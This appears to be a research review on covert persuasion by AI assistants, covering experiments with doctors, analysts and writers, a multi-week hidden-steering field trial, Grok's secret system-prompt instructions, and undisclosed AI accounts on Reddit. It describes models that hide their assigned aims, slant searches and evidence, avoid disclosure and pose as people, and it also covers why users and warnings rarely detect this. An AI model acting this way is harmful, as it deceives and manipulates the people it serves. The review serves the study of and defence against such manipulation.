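Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 225 doctors from 42 countries on cases from neurocritical care, a field they all worked in. Without knowing it, each doctor used the same AI model under two sets of instructions, one to steer the doctor towards the correct decision and the other towards a harmful one.

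The doctors made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful instructions and 49% with the harmful ones. Their rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and clinical experience gave no clear protection.

These figures compare doctors who had a sabotaging assistant with doctors who had a good one, not with doctors working alone. They therefore combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Greubel and colleagues could separate the two because some of their investors had no adviser. Even so, the rise from 2% to 49% is so large that the loss of good advice probably doesn't explain most of it.

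### Analysts whose coding agent favoured one side

A saboteur needs bad or selective arguments, which somebody could in principle catch. An experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, removed this weakness by using only choices on which competent people disagree. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported the results for 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment.

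The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Their task was to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. On the way they had to make four decisions:

- measure productivity per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- compare farms by adjusting their productivity levels for other differences, or by comparing changes over time
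- assess the effect on all member farms or only on those enrolled in the programme
- count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

For each of these decisions, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers secretly instructed the agent to make the best honest case for that option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German technology site, adds that the agent was told not to falsify data and to drop its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers concealed only that they had assigned the agent an option to favour.

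Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) than when it favoured the alternative (14%). According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, neither research experience nor education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

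#### Why the agent was so influential

Part of the explanation is that the agent usually spoke first. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The article compares this with anchoring, the tendency for the first figure or proposal in a discussion to shape what follows, which also happens when a human colleague makes the proposal.

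But when the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched. In the registered analysis, disagreement from the agent raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. Some analysts may have been persuaded, and others may have gone along because they saw no great harm in either option. The study cannot distinguish the two, but the effect on the final report is the same.

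#### The weaker result for the recommendation

The agent's lean had much less effect on the final recommendation. It raised the chance of a given recommendation by 17 points, but a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the lean had no effect (p = 0.069), which misses the usual 5% standard. The lean was also associated with a 23-point increase in people recommending a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result did not meet the standard either (p = 0.110).

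This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the analysts' earlier decisions affected what they could reasonably recommend. The cooperative's board wanted the programme to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%. If the estimate is above that threshold for yield per hectare but below it for yield per unit of cost, the analyst's choice of measure largely settles the recommendation.

The agent's assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and with only 50 people, some of the fit may be due to chance. The result still suggests how a company could influence a conclusion without arguing for it.

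#### Reasons without a source

When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The other 85% may still have known of the agent's part. Someone asked to justify a statistical method normally gives reasons for it without saying who first suggested them, and the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. The 15% figure is better evidence of what readers of such a report can learn. A manager who receives it sees a specialist's name and sound reasons, with no sign that the reasons came from software. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

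Errors would not reveal the agent's influence either. According to 凤凰网, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips decided only which way the agent leaned, so the groups with and without AI may have differed in other ways, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product. But the gap in serious flaws is so large that differences between the groups probably don't explain all of it.

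A manager who banned the agent to keep analysts independent might therefore receive worse work. The user's situation here is very different from that of the misled doctors, because the agent improved the analysis and both options in each decision were defensible. The harm, if there was any, was that the person who signed the report had not really made the choices in it.

For a society, the harm depends more on whether the leans point in the same direction. In the experiment they were random, so across many analysts they would mostly cancel out. But KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. 凤凰网 relays the researchers' warning that teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. If the same software settled the same questions in ten reports, their agreement is little better evidence than a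 single report.

The experiment used a single task with artificial data, in a field that was new to the analysts. Almost a third of them had no more than two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations are unlikely to account for the whole 72-point effect, although analysts who knew farming might have held firmer views.

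### Writing assistants that finish the sentence

Unlike the agent, which gave the analysts an argument they could recognize as one, autocomplete only suggests the next few words of a text the user is already writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to test whether such suggestions can change opinions on a public issue. They call the effect latent persuasion and compare it to the way default settings influence people's choices.

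Researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early language model. About a second and a half after they stopped typing, the assistant suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word or ignore. They could also ask for another.

For half of these users, the software secretly inserted an instruction before their text telling the model to explain why social media is good. For the rest, the instruction used "bad" instead of "good". In the first tests, when a writer argued firmly against the assigned view, the model's suggestions supported the writer's view instead. Jakesch and colleagues therefore inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions in line with the assigned view.

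Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion. The researchers asked other questions before the main one about social media, so that people would be less likely to repeat what they had just written. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people like to appear consistent.

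Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments involving 2,582 people, reported in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, March 2026). The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's opinions again moved towards the assistant's position.

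Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that biased suggestions shifted people's opinions by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and that opinions shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. That is about as far as the overt conversation moved people in the trial by Velez and colleagues, and ten times as far as the hidden remarks in that trial did. The comparison is rough because the topics differed. But people using the writing assistant were thinking about the disputed issue the whole time, while a passing remark in an answer about something else is easy to skip.

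#### Why warnings failed

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also told people about the bias, but neither a warning before the task nor a debriefing afterwards meaningfully reduced the shift. The debriefing result is surprising because a disclaimer after a message usually works at first, even if its effect fades. The warning was also less effective than the card in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which halved a chatbot's influence.

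The wording may explain some of this difference. Particle.news describes the warnings as being about possible bias or misinformation, while the British card stated the chatbot's actual aim.

Writing with autocomplete may also make people easier to persuade, because it leaves them little time to think of objections. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with a biased assistant, and analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. They found that suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished working out their own ideas. The writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, rather than what they thought, and built on it.

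Topics that the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control, because they could edit or reject anything. Someone who feels this way may assume that a warning about bias applies to other people. This explanation fits the interviews, but nobody has tested it against the simpler possibility that the warnings were too vague.

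#### Slanted models in political conversation

Models with hidden political leanings have also influenced people in ordinary chat. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and colleagues had Democrats and Republicans discuss American political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model before making decisions about those topics. The participants did not know which model they had. In one of the two experiments, the topics were unfamiliar, so people were forming an opinion instead of defending one.

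Such people depend most on their persuasion knowledge, but they have no reason to use it when the slant is hidden. The design also includes a neutral model for comparison, unlike the study by Jakesch and colleagues, whose control group had no assistant. This makes it possible to separate the effect of the slant from the effect of using AI.

### How many people notice

Few people in these studies realised that somebody was steering them, but the researchers counted different things.

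| Study | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | Unprompted comments about an ulterior motive | 13.2% with a hidden target, 28.9% with tactics as well, 0% with the neutral chatbot |
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Unprompted comments about an ulterior motive | 8.1%, 9.7% and 2.5% |
| Barrit and colleagues | Doctors who reported suspecting steering or manipulation | 2 of 225 |
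| Barrit and colleagues | Doctors who made a harmful decision and reported anything unusual about the AI | 49 of 190 |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Analysts who suspected that somebody had assigned the agent's lean | None |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writers who were aware of the bias in the suggestions | Fewer than half |

Counting unprompted comments misses people who were suspicious but said nothing. Asking people directly leads to false reports, since some people in the e-book experiment said that even the neutral chatbot was biased.

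The doctors' answers show how much the definition matters. About a quarter of those who made a harmful decision found something odd about the AI, but almost none concluded that it was steering them. Perhaps they assumed the bad advice was a mistake, since AI models do make them. A company that wanted to hide its aim would benefit from this confusion.

User satisfaction does not reliably reveal manipulation. In the shopping cases, 86.8% of people called the chatbot with a hidden target helpful, and 78.9% did when it also had a list of tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral chatbot. For emotional problems, the figures were 86.4%, 75.6% and 87.1%, so a company that surveyed its users about advice on a quarrel with a friend could not tell the chatbot with only a hidden target from the neutral one.

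The tactics seem to have made the chatbot more noticeable but no more effective, at least for purchases. However, 13.2% and 28.9% are only about 5 and 11 people out of 38. If the pattern is real, a company with a hidden aim would do best to leave out the tactics, which would also give its users even less to notice.

Low detection rates matter less if one person's discovery can protect everyone else. A detection rate of two doctors in 225, a little under 1%, would mean thousands of people among a million users. But each of them would have only a suspicion about a private conversation, and some users of honest assistants would also complain. In the emotional cases, for example, one of about 40 participants suspected the neutral chatbot.

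### The missing comparison

These experiments show that an assistant with a hidden aim can steer people. Most of them cannot show that hiding the aim caused the effect, because they have no comparison group that knew the aim before using the same assistant.

The shopping results do not show how much of the effect came from concealment. Participants moved to a worse purchase in 28% of cases with the neutral chatbot and 61% with the chatbot that had a hidden target, a difference of 33 percentage points. Testing concealment would require another group that used the second chatbot after reading which product it would promote. Concealment contributed nothing if 61% of that group still moved to a worse purchase, and about half the effect if 45% did. Sabour and colleagues write that hidden objectives are enough to cause harm, but their comparison shows only that an objective is enough without a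 list of tactics, not that it has to be hidden.

The few experiments that did tell people something, such as those with the British chatbot, the sponsored e-books and the bank, had mixed results. Another group in the bank experiment helps to explain why its disclosure changed so little. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that these investors took advice from a person, knowing that the adviser's pay depended on their choice. When the human adviser promoted the worse fund, 49% still chose correctly, compared with 34% or 35% when a chatbot did. The chatbot's better arguments are a more likely reason for this difference than the disclosure, because investors who knew about the bank's interest did no better against the chatbot than those who didn't. Another AI model rated the messages for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, giving the chatbot's an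 average of 6.2 and the humans' 4.7, and this gap accounted for most of the difference in results.

Concealment may have mattered more to Anthropic's analysts. When two options are equally defensible, an adviser's preference is useful mainly as a sign of what a competent colleague would do. A preference chosen by coin flip doesn't provide that information, although the arguments for it are just as good. A further experiment could tell a new group of analysts about the coin flip. If they still followed the agent 86% of the time, as the original group did, the cause would be its arguments or its habit of speaking first. If agreement fell close to 50%, the original analysts had been deferring to what they thought was the agent's judgement.

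## A field trial of eight weeks of hidden steering against one overt conversation

Most of these experiments had people use an unfamiliar assistant once, on a task the researchers had chosen. Velez and colleagues built an assistant that people used for weeks on whatever they liked, and gave some of them a version that secretly argued about universal basic income. Others had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued about it openly. The trial therefore measured covert and overt persuasion on the same issue, with the same questions and in the same pool of people.

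### How the trial worked

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 7,100 started the first survey, 4,423 enrolled, and 3,160 were active enough to enter the trial. They were more Democratic than registered voters in those states (52% versus 39%) and more likely to have voted in 2024 (83% versus 72%).

The assistant could search the web, hold spoken conversations and import a user's preferences from another service. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which only 28% did during the trial's main eight weeks. For four weeks before that, no user's assistant had instructions about basic income. Users got used to the assistant during this time, and their ratings of it rose.

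The researchers then randomly assigned 1,422 participants to eight weeks with an assistant that had the secret instruction, and the other 1,738 to the same assistant without it. During the final survey, 632 people in the second group had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view of basic income, and the remaining 1,106 chatted about autumn.

The assistant had secret instructions to watch for conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. At most once per conversation, it could mention basic income in passing, explain what it was, and add a sentence or two supporting its assigned side "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". The topic should have helped the hidden assistant. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because everyday questions about work and money offer openings for it, and because they expected opinions on it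 to be easy to move, since politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas.

The assistant argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. It was difficult to make it raise the subject equally often on both sides. In tests on real opening messages, the assistant using the first draft of the instruction brought up basic income in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for it and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. An automated method for improving prompts narrowed the gap, but the gap widened again in live use. After a week, 29% of the people whose assistant argued for basic income had seen it mentioned, compared with 16% of those whose assistant argued against it. Nearly two-thirds of the steered participants therefore had the version that raised the subject less often.

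### The size of the two effects

Eight weeks of hidden steering moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations (SD) towards the assistant's side (95% range 0 to 0.069). One overt conversation moved it 0.358 SD (95% range 0.305 to 0.412).

The hidden effect is barely statistically significant. Velez and colleagues had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for opinion moving in the assistant's direction, and it gave p = 0.025. In the more common two-sided test, that result would be right at the usual 5% limit. The gap between the two effects is much more certain. Even if the hidden effect was at the top of its estimated range, the effect of the overt conversation was five times as large.

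Both models could persuade people. Before the trial, the researchers tested them on 1,000 other people. Each person had a single conversation with one of the models, which either argued against their view of basic income or talked about something else. DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

### Why the hidden effect was so small

Velez and colleagues explain the gap with an idea from the political scientist John Zaller, who pointed out that people must receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) had already used this idea to argue that laboratory studies overlook the difficulty of finding an audience. An assistant that people already use has an audience but still has to deliver the message to them.

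Participants held 202,521 conversations over the eight weeks, or about 64 each. The steered assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations, or roughly two per person. Four in ten people never saw it mentioned.

Suitable topics were scarce, but the assistant also missed most of its openings to mention basic income. By one count, each participant had about 18 conversations that offered some opening, and the assistant mentioned basic income in 11% of them. A bolder instruction could therefore have reached many more people. Ordinary use might produce fewer openings than the trial did, because the researchers added material chosen to create them. Exposure had built up slowly until midway through the trial, when they added a lead story to the assistant's daily digest and, a week later, suggested conversation starters. Everyone received both.

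To estimate the effect on people the steering actually reached, the researchers counted those who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The secret instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points. If the instruction changed opinions only through these conversations, the effect on the people it reached was 0.068 SD, with a range from zero to 0.136. The average then follows from reach and acceptance:

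*0.51 × 0.068 SD ≈ 0.034 SD*

The assumption is reasonable but not exact, because some people saw basic income mentioned without a clear argument for the assigned side. If those mentions also shifted their views, the 0.068 figure is a little too high.

On average, the overt conversation had about 10.5 times the effect of hidden steering. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the hidden effect, so the remaining factor of about five reflects a difference in acceptance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* observes that exposure to digital content usually varies far more than its persuasiveness, but here the hidden remarks' weakness mattered more than their limited reach. That is partly because the researchers supplied the overt chatbot with an audience, which a real campaign would have to find. The remarks' weakness is unsurprising, given laboratory evidence that chatbots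 persuade by supplying a lot of information.

#### Whether more remarks would have helped

Velez and colleagues also looked for a larger effect among people who were likely to see more remarks. They replayed each person's conversations from before the trial to predict how often basic income would come up. Among steered participants, the third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 conversations in which the assistant argued about basic income, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. The top third's opinions moved no further, and the researchers conclude that more exposure did not produce a larger effect.

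The trial was too small to show whether the effect of steering accumulates over repeated conversations. Steered participants had an average of 1.2 steered conversations and moved 0.034 SD, or about 0.028 SD per conversation. If every conversation added the same amount, the third of participants with the most steered conversations would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the third with the fewest, and the trial could easily have missed a difference that small. Steady repetition over a year might therefore add up, or people might stop paying attention to it.

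#### How large an open campaign would match it

Hidden steering had an average effect of 0.034, compared with 0.358 for one overt conversation. A company could therefore match the average effect of its hidden steering by holding one overt conversation with about 9.5% of its users. For an assistant with ten million users, that is about 950,000 conversations.

An open campaign would struggle to arrange so many conversations. Only about one in 700 of the voters e-mailed for the trial started the first survey. A campaign offering a single chat might do better, since the trial asked for weeks of participation, but unlike the trial, it probably wouldn't pay people. The company with the hidden instruction doesn't need to invite anyone, although its average effect may be close to zero.

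Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about open campaigns, but it is less reassuring about a popular assistant, because covert persuasion does not require users to agree to a debate.

### When people are already discussing the subject

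Basic income was nearly always a digression from what the user had asked. A side experiment during the first four weeks tested hidden steering on a subject people were already discussing. From 21 to 29 July, the researchers randomly assigned one of two secret instructions about social media and mental health to the assistant of each of the 4,423 people who had enrolled. The instructions took effect only when a user brought up social media.

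One version of the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health. It was instructed not to bring up harms unprompted, to acknowledge the user's objections only briefly, and never to disclose that it favoured one side. It also encouraged people to switch on web search, then worded the searches to find favourable evidence. If a user seemed distressed, it was instructed to stop advocating and help. The other version gave roughly equal weight to benefits and harms.

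People with the slanted assistant ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media on a five-question index. That is about five times the average effect of the hidden remarks on basic income, and nearly half the effect of the overt conversation. The average covers everyone who answered the survey, including anyone who had not raised social media, so those who did may have moved further. The assistant had far more room to argue than it did with basic income, because a user who asks about social media expects several paragraphs about it, and a one-sided answer can be long without seeming out of place.

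The slant mostly changed what people believed about harm. Agreement that heavy use harms young people's mental health and agreement that scientists consider social media harmful each fell by 0.18 to 0.19 SD. Support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.045 SD, which could be due to chance. An assistant that misrepresents the evidence may therefore take longer to change which policies people support, if it changes them at all.

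The effect also faded after the researchers removed the instructions.

| When people answered | Effect of the slanted assistant (SD) |
|---|---|
| While the instructions were active | 0.17 |
| Three weeks after the first measurement | 0.10 |
| Five to eight weeks after it | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About nine weeks after the instructions ended | 0.03, not distinguishable from zero |

The researchers did not register this experiment in advance. They compared the slanted assistant with a deliberately balanced one, which may have made some people more worried about social media than an unmodified assistant would have. The 0.168 SD gap between the two may therefore overstate how far the slant moved people.

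For subjects that users raise, the result suggests that a company would gain acceptance but lose control over how many people it reaches. Suppose everyone who raises a subject moves by 0.168 SD. If a fifth of users raise it, the average shift across all users is about 0.034 SD, the same as for basic income. If only one in a hundred does, the average is less than 0.002 SD. People seldom raise elections with an assistant, which limits this kind of persuasion in politics, but they often ask about products, health and money.

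### What users noticed and how they reacted

Even the restrained remarks about basic income made some users suspicious. After eight weeks, steered participants agreed slightly more that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend (by 0.11 SD each). Willingness to keep using it fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one user in seven answering one point lower.

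This evidence of a backlash is fragile. After correction for the number of questions asked, all four results have a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Steered participants trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, though the researchers paid everyone to use it regularly. The researchers did not ask participants what view the assistant was promoting, so the trial cannot show how many could have named basic income.

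Hidden steering caused almost as much suspicion as the overt conversation, relative to how far each moved opinion. Hidden steering raised the sense of being persuaded by 0.128 SD and moved opinion by 0.034 SD, a ratio of about 3.8. The overt conversation raised them by 1.55 and 0.358 SD, a ratio of about 4.3. The comparison is rough because both figures for hidden steering are uncertain, and because people were rating eight weeks with an assistant under hidden steering but only a single chat in the overt condition. But if the ratios are about right, a company that made its assistant's hidden remarks bolder to change opinions more would arouse nearly as much suspicion per unit of opinion change as an open campaign.

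The open approach also annoyed people more. Participants rated the overt conversation 0.45 SD less favourably overall than the control group rated its chat about autumn. Separately, Velez and colleagues generated new replies, under the overt instruction, to 437 messages that had prompted a hidden remark. They scored both versions with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The hidden version scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply also raised basic income. An assistant that openly campaigned at every opportunity would probably lose users faster than one that dropped hints.

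Users may react more strongly to being told about a bias than to vaguely sensing one. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, the stronger warning that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made people 0.20 SD less willing to have an AI challenge their political and economic opinions again. It also lowered their trust in AI chatbots in general by 0.10 SD and their support for politicians using AI to gather policy information by 0.24 SD.

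The warning concerned only ChatGPT, so the drop in general trust is some of the first direct evidence that a scandal at one company could hurt others. But the drop was small, self-reported and measured minutes later, and ChatGPT is so well known that some people may have had it in mind when they answered about chatbots generally. A warning that doesn't accuse a specific company may avoid the damage. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found that telling people about AI's capacity to persuade lowered their trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

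### How fair the comparison is

The trial's timing favoured the overt conversation, because people gave their opinions immediately after it, while the hidden remarks might have been days or weeks old. Among steered participants who had an opening for a remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for everyone and about two-fifths of the overt effect. This is only suggestive, since people who talk about money or work on a given day may differ from those who don't, but the fading of the remarks' effect probably explains part of the gap between hidden and overt persuasion.

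Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long both effects lasted, but they cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. Other studies give some idea of how much might have remained. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on opinions about immigration fell from 0.363 to 0.206 of a point on a five-point scale after five weeks, so 57% remained. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained after a month.

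Participants could also see the overt chatbot's aim without being told. Stating it might have halved the effect, as a card quoting the chatbot's instructions did in the British experiment. Warnings in the experiments on AI literacy similarly cut persuasion by 48%, and people who also learned which side the chatbot would take were no better protected than those who read only the general warning.

The table applies these corrections to the overt effect and compares the results with the hidden effect of 0.034 SD.

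| Overt conversation | Estimated effect (SD) | Compared with hidden steering |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.36 | About 10 times |
| About a month later | 0.13 to 0.20 | 4 to 6 times |
| With its aim stated beforehand | 0.17 to 0.19 | About 5 times |
| Both | 0.06 to 0.11 | 2 to 3 times |

The last row assumes that the two reductions multiply, which nobody has tested. It is also biased against the overt conversation, because many of the hidden remarks came in the last three weeks and had less than a month to fade. The overt conversation still has the larger effect, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. If the true hidden effect is near the top of its range, the two effects could be about equal.

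In the contest with debaters and canvassers, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the overt effect here declined at the same rate, about 0.05 SD would remain, not far above the hidden effect. A company can also leave a secret instruction in place for years, while a campaign has to persuade people to come back for another conversation.

#### What participants knew, and what the company could have done

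Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form said they might encounter persuasive information. If the form reduced persuasion as much as the literacy warning did, hidden steering would move unwarned users by about 0.065 SD instead of 0.034. The true difference is probably smaller, because people read the form weeks before the steering began, whereas those in the literacy experiments read the warning just before they chatted. The overt group had also read the form, so it may have weakened the effect of the overt conversation too.

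The steering also relied only on a system prompt. A company could instead train its model to persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, such training raised the average effect of openly available models by about a third, but the same proportional gain would bring the hidden effect to only about 0.045 SD. Training might help more by teaching the model to recognize good openings for persuasion, since the assistant did not use most of them. Most participants also used only DeepSeek, which was the less persuasive of the two models in the test before the trial.

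The researchers expect smaller effects on polarised subjects and in prominent elections, where people have firmer views. Instead of targeting one issue, a company could lean left or right on every subject, which would give it more chances to influence users but also give auditors more places to find the slant.

The effect of a longer relationship with the assistant is harder to judge. Participants had used their assistants for about a month before the steering began. Those who trusted the assistant by then moved by 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, an assistant that someone has relied on for years could steer them further than this one steered its users.

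The trial does not show how much the secrecy itself mattered, because the two methods also differed in length, timing and subject. Velez and colleagues suggest that effective, undetected persuasion may be hard to achieve through instructions alone. Their evidence supports this only for brief remarks about something the user did not ask about. In earlier experiments, assistants strongly steered shoppers and analysts on the tasks they had brought, mostly without their noticing.

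## What has been observed in deployed systems

Velez and colleagues wrote their assistant's secret instruction themselves, so they knew which users to compare. Outside an experiment, somebody first has to discover that an assistant is steering people, and nobody has kept a comparison group. Most real cases therefore show what somebody hid and how it was discovered, but provide little evidence of how many people the assistant persuaded.

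### Secret instructions in Grok

The best-known case of a hidden political instruction involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated topics, such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company did not name the person, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts and monitor its replies around the clock.

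Users noticed Grok's claims about South Africa within hours because the replies were public and unrelated to their questions. In the basic income trial, by contrast, the assistant followed its instruction in private conversations and raised the subject only where it was relevant. No one has measured whether Grok's claims changed opinions about South Africa.

Three months earlier, users had gotten Grok to display its system prompt and found a subtler instruction, which told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the line. Users would have struggled to detect the instruction from Grok's replies, because an answer that leaves out certain sources looks normal. Reading the system prompt would not expose a slant that came from training, because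 training leaves no instruction in the prompt.

If xAI's explanations are true, one employee could change what a popular assistant told its users without the approval of the company's leaders. xAI's promise to publish its system prompts helps in such cases only if the published version is the one in use.

### Pressure on chatbots from outside

Politicians have openly tried to change chatbots' answers. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over chatbots that had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The same month, Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Both demands were public, so critics could respond to them. But users cannot easily tell whether a company has quietly adjusted its chatbot's answers in response,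 so open pressure can still lead to a hidden slant.

Others try to influence the text that chatbots draw on. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that publish enormous numbers of articles but have few human readers, and some researchers suspect that the articles are meant for AI. If so, the attempt is hidden from both AI companies and their users. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. It had deliberately asked about those claims, so the figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that only about 5% of the replies they collected contained the network's false claims, mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. Neither test measured what readers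 believed afterwards.

### AI accounts that posed as people on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released.

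Everyone who posts on this forum expects replies that try to change their mind, so the persuasion was overt. But the researchers hid that software was writing the comments and that the exchange was an experiment. For some comments, they also used language models to guess the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, used a language model to choose the best, and published it after a random delay.

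The accounts also made up identities and experiences. Jaidka and Ahmed found claims of a personal identity in 43% of the comments and appeals to personal experience in 65%. These percentages are approximate because a language model did most of the classification. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, mentions accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An AI label would have mattered much more here than it did in the experiments with chatbots, because it would have revealed that the personal stories were false. Evidence about tax policy is equally good whether it comes from a machine or a person.

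Three-quarters of the comments cited outside sources, whereas earlier studies had found that most human counterarguments on the forum make no claim to authority. Moderators might be able to use this difference to find such accounts, but the human comments came from other threads, so the difference may partly reflect their topics.

The forum learned of the accounts because the researchers told the moderators about them on 17 March 2025, after the experiment ended. The moderators told users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

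The only evidence of an effect is the deltas that individual accounts received, reportedly between 6 and 12 each. According to Linch, the accounts were more persuasive than 98% of the forum's real users. In an earlier OpenAI test, where paid reviewers rated arguments written for similar posts, the same family of model reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch considers the Reddit result more realistic because people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie.

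That is reasonable about the lying, but the audience was unusual because these people had asked strangers to argue with them. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say in public that day, so it doesn't show what they thought a month later. Some users also asked how the researchers knew that the posters were human. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people outside a paid survey when they are already willing to hear arguments.

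### Influence campaigns run with ChatGPT's help

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT for office work and hid who was behind the material they spread. Neither campaign tried to persuade people through the chatbot itself.

The Russian campaign worked through the Social Research Center, which claimed to study Latin America's Indian diaspora and its relations with India. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local researchers, who apparently worked in good faith, unaware that Russians ran it. The campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a fake recording,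 released during protests in Bolivia, in which a water company employee said the government was about to cut off La Paz's supply. The government denied the claim.

The operators of the Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and offered their articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran to news sites. About a dozen sites published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. According to Antoniuk, one site had almost two million Facebook followers, though that figure reflects the site's possible audience, not how many people read the articles. The operators also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which got few likes or replies.

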